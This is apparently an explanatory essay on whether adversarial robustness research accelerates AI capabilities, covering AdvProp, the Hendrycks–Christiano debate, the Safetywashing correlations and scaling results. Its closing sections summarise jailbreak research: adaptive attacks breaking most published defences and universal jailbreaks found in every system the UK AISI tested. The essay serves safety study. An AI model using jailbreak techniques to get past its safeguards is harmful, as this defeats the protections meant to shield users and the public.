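From September 2019 to June 2021, the record rose by 2.1 points, or 0.1 points a month. Neither the first record nor the last used AdvProp, so AdvProp does not inflate this rate. Xie and colleagues' baseline for B8 was 84.8%, so AdvProp added 0.7 points, or about seven months of progress at that rate. But RandAugment had already reached 85.0% with the smaller B7, and AdvProp and the larger network together added only 0.5 points to that, or about five months of progress.

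The estimate could be too low. MaxUp, which trains on the worst of several random distortions of each picture, probably started from a network trained with AdvProp, so its result doesn't show when the record would have been broken without AdvProp. The next result above 85.5% in the table came 15 months after AdvProp, which is roughly an upper limit. It is a generous limit because, without AdvProp, researchers would have had a lower record to beat.

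There are better reasons to think the estimate is too high. Google could have used AdvProp's extra computation for a longer training run or a larger network. AdvProp was also not ahead of what researchers could already do with more data. Facebook researchers had reached 86.4% in June 2019 with a network pre-trained on Instagram pictures. On 11 November 2019, ten days before the AdvProp paper, another Google team published Noisy Student, which reached 87.4%, and a later version of the paper reported 88.4%. In Noisy Student, a trained network labels 300 million unlabelled pictures, and a larger network learns from them under heavy augmentation and dropout, then labels them again for the next round. Quoc Le worked on both Google projects. AdvProp therefore brought forward the record for training on ImageNet alone, probably by a few months, but not the overall record.

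Two later entries in the table also used a worst-case method. MaxUp is a close relative of adversarial training, and NFNet-F6 used SAM. This counts in favour of the idea behind adversarial training, but the gain from SAM was again small, from 86.0% to 86.3% on the slightly smaller NFNet-F5.

A few months of progress on one image benchmark is worth much less than a few months of progress in AI generally. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a technique that saved 10% of the computation would equal about five weeks of algorithmic progress. No published experiment shows that a robustness technique saves even 10% of the computation needed to pretrain a current language model.

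### Research for security and research for accuracy

Many of the papers with the largest gains, including the one on SAM, were not trying to improve safety. Xie and colleagues mentioned improved image recognition in their title, and Microsoft researchers used embedding perturbations to rank higher on public language model leaderboards. Zhu and colleagues wrote that they were setting aside the security benefits of adversarial training to study its effect on generalization.

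"Spillover" suggests a by-product, as when a network trained to resist attacks also happens to become more accurate. The word fits AdvProp and FreeLB less well, because they used attacks from robustness research specifically to improve benchmark results. Both still depended on that research, since they use projected gradient descent and would have taken a different form without it. But restraint by safety researchers in 2019 would not have stopped them, because the attacks had been public for years and the teams that applied them were looking for accuracy.

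The performance gains from AugMix, robust transfer and Adv-RM are closer to true by-products of robustness research, because their developers wanted robustness or reliability as well as performance. But the evidence that these methods sped up general progress is no stronger than for the other methods.

### The debate over capabilities externalities

In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside rated open problems in AI safety partly by how much progress on each would also advance general capability. They thought adversarial robustness research could easily avoid this effect. Nearly all methods for images did not improve accuracy on unaltered images, and adversarial training greatly reduced it. For text, they thought automated attacks did little for general capability, but adversarial examples written by people seemed to help.

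Their claim about images fits most of the evidence, with AdvProp as an exception, but their claim about text does not fit the controlled experiments well. Training with ALUM's automatic perturbations worked better than longer ordinary training, while examples that people wrote to fool a model helped mainly on similar material.

The argument continued in January 2023 in the comments on a forum post, *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said that capability and alignment research were almost the same thing and that each had helped the other. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, disagreed that making AI systems smarter would make them safe. But he also argued against avoiding all safety work that improves capability, such as robustness research, because that would mean giving up realistic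 approaches to safety in return for small delays.

Hendrycks replied that plenty of research improves safety without raising ordinary accuracy, including most adversarial robustness research. He agreed that the goal is to improve the balance between safety and capability, but he did not trust researchers to judge that balance case by case. They have strong incentives to make models more capable, he argued, and can talk themselves into believing that the work is worthwhile. He preferred the simpler rule of trying to affect general capability as little as possible.

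Christiano answered that unreliability keeps machine learning out of many applications, so any robustness work that succeeds in practice makes products more valuable. He proposed to value research as

$$\text{safety progress}-X\times\text{acceleration of AI}$$

where $X$ is the harm done by a unit of acceleration. In his example, one project yields ten units of safety and one of capability, and another yields one unit of safety and none of capability. The first is better whenever $10-X>1$, that is, for any $X$ below 9. Hendrycks's rule would favour the second. Christiano also guessed that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities entirely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He thought people in the safety community tended to overestimate how much their research mattered to AI progress.

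Hendrycks distinguished making a product more valuable from making a model more generally capable. Safer systems may attract more investment, but he considered that effect very small compared with working on capability directly. In vision, he took ImageNet accuracy as the main measure of general capability because it predicts performance on many other tasks. He wrote that if robustness research ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, capabilities researchers would flood into the field and safety researchers should work on something else.

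AdvProp came close to meeting that condition in November 2019, when an adversarial method held the record for networks trained only on ImageNet. Developers then moved to more data and different architectures, which gained more for the same effort, rather than flooding into adversarial methods. A safety researcher who had applied Hendrycks's rule then might have left the field because of an advantage that lasted a few months.

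Some writers think even small accelerations are dangerous. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a forum essay from 2023, quotes Christiano's view that safety research contributes only a small part of total capability progress, and argues against relying on it. According to the essay, a small push early on an exponential curve has large consequences later. But on a pure exponential the push doesn't buy more and more time. Suppose capability, on some scale, doubles every $T$ months, and a new technique multiplies it once by $1+a$. Every later milestone then arrives earlier by

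$$T\log_2(1+a)$$

With a doubling time of 12 months, a 5% gain brings a milestone forward by less than four weeks, whether the milestone is one year away or ten. The effect would grow only if the technique also raised the rate of progress, for instance by attracting investment. Hendrycks believed this had happened outside robustness research, when OpenAI's work on training models to follow instructions made ChatGPT possible much earlier and ChatGPT then drew billions of dollars into the field. No robustness technique has had a comparable effect on investment.

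### Correlations between robustness and capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such arguments with measurement. The title refers to presenting a capability advance as a safety advance. Hendrycks supplied the idea for the paper, so it is not independent of his earlier position, but anyone with the same test scores can use the method.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests and rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A model's capability score is then

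$$C_i=\sum_{j=1}^{12}B_{ij}\,w_j$$

where $B_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of model $i$ on test $j$, and the weights $w_j$ are the first principal component. These are the weights, with squares adding up to 1, that spread the models out as much as possible. If models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, this single number captures most of the differences between them. Here it captured about 71% of the variance.

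Next, Ren and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between the capability score and the score on each safety test. This measure compares only the order of the models, so it is 100% if both scores rank them identically and −100% if one ranking is the reverse of the other. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 in robustness, it is 80%. Two ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, and they treated anything below 40% as low. They repeated the calculation with training computation in place of the capability score. For image networks, they measured capability by ImageNet accuracy and compared 63 adversarially trained networks.

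| Robustness test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE (typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences) | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ (stronger word changes) | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by a language model | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Jailbreaks computed from gradients | −28.4% | −9.2% |
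| ImageNet-A (hard natural photographs) | 97.9% | – |
| PGD attack on ImageNet, budget of 8 | −41.8% | – |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse. More capable chat models tended to resist jailbreaks slightly less well, but more capable models nearly always did better on Adversarial NLI and ImageNet-A. AdvGLUE's attacks seem to have added little that was distinctive, because the unaltered GLUE tasks it uses had a 61.7% correlation with capability.

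Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed sets of difficult examples are more likely to measure general capability than attacks computed against a model. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the jailbreaks were fixed too. Other researchers had prepared them in advance and transferred them to the models under test. Another difference is that a model needs skill to answer a hard inference question but can resist a jailbreak by refusing. Its ability to follow complicated instructions may even help the attacker.

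The line between safety and capability tests is a little arbitrary. Ren and colleagues put Adversarial NLI among the safety tests but used HellaSwag and WinoGrande, both built using adversarial filtering, to compute the capability score.

How closely calibration tracked accuracy depended on how calibration was measured. Root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of 20.1% with accuracy in language models and 15.2% in image networks. The Brier score, another common measure, had correlations of 95.5% and 98.5%. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. One that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores $0.6\times0.4=0.24$, which is worse, though both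 are perfectly calibrated. A developer could therefore improve the Brier score by making a model more accurate and report the result as better calibration.

Research on corruption robustness has had a similar problem. Ren and colleagues note that early papers proposed measures that correct for clean accuracy, such as Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative mCE, but later work returned to measures that do not.

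### Why the correlations do not settle causation

Ren and colleagues' method is suited to testing whether a safety benchmark measures something other than capability. It can't show whether robustness research made models more capable, because a correlation doesn't show what caused it. The correlation for Adversarial NLI could be high because larger models became robust as a side effect, because training on adversarial examples made models more capable, or because more computation improved both. The even higher correlation with training computation makes the third explanation more plausible, but developers who spend more on computation also tend to have better data and more experienced staff.

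Low correlations are just as hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher adversarially trains a small and a large network, each with two perturbation budgets:

| Network | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Low | 60% | 30% |
| Small | High | 50% | 40% |
| Large | Low | 70% | 40% |
| Large | High | 60% | 50% |

The larger network is ten points better on both measures at either budget. Raising the budget adds ten points of robustness to either network and lowers its clean accuracy by ten points. Size and budget both have strong effects, yet the correlation between clean accuracy and robustness over the four networks is exactly zero. The −41.8% correlation for PGD on ImageNet may also mix effects, since it comes entirely from adversarially trained networks. It could reflect the budgets researchers chose as much as any general relation between capability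 and robustness.

Developers' training choices also affect the jailbreak results. One developer may train a weaker model to refuse very readily while another releases a stronger model with little refusal training. That alone would produce a negative correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance, even if greater capability made every model easier to protect.

Controlled experiments avoid these problems by changing one thing at a time. Comparing ALUM with a longer-trained BERT is better evidence of causation than a correlation across dozens of unrelated models, though it covers only one model and one training recipe.

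### Whether scale brings robustness

If larger models become robust without special effort, much of the apparent benefit of robustness research may come from scale. Scale and varied data have greatly improved robustness to unusual but natural pictures. Noisy Student, designed for accuracy, classified 83.7% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with 44.7% for EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp, a robustness technique. Its mean corruption error was also lower, at 28.3 compared with 52.9. Noisy Student used a much larger network and 300 million more pictures, so the comparison is little evidence of which method is more efficient, but it shows that work on accuracy could improve robustness more than a robustness technique did. Alex Fang and colleagues (2022) later found that CLIP's unusual robustness to natural shifts came mainly from the diversity of its training pictures, rather than from their number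 or from learning from captions.

Scale has helped much less against adversaries. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) fitted scaling laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, varying network size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images. Their best network classified about 74% of images correctly under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record. Ordinary networks classify nearly 100% of the dataset's clean images correctly. The fitted curves levelled off near 90%, and reaching that level would take an impractical amount of computation. The researchers estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacks change an image so much that its original label is no longer correct. All of these networks were trained adversarially, so scale improved that defence rather than replacing it.

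Nikolaus Howe and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern when they attacked language models whose parameter counts spanned three orders of magnitude. Without a defence, larger models were not consistently more robust. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to learn a defence, but each example took more computation. When the computation for adversarial training doubled, an attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own computation. The required increase was larger for larger models, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage.

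In January 2025, Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported that letting their o1 reasoning models think for longer reduced the success rate of many attacks, often to nearly zero, without adversarial training against those attacks. This is some evidence that a general capability can improve robustness. But extra thinking helped little when the rules were ambiguous about whether the model should comply, because an attacker could exploit the ambiguity instead of the model's mistakes.

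Later tests against determined attackers were less encouraging. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences for language models and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. Finding jailbreaks had become much harder in some cases. For two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Developers were also adding safeguards during those months, so the increase doesn't show that greater capability alone made the newer model harder to break.
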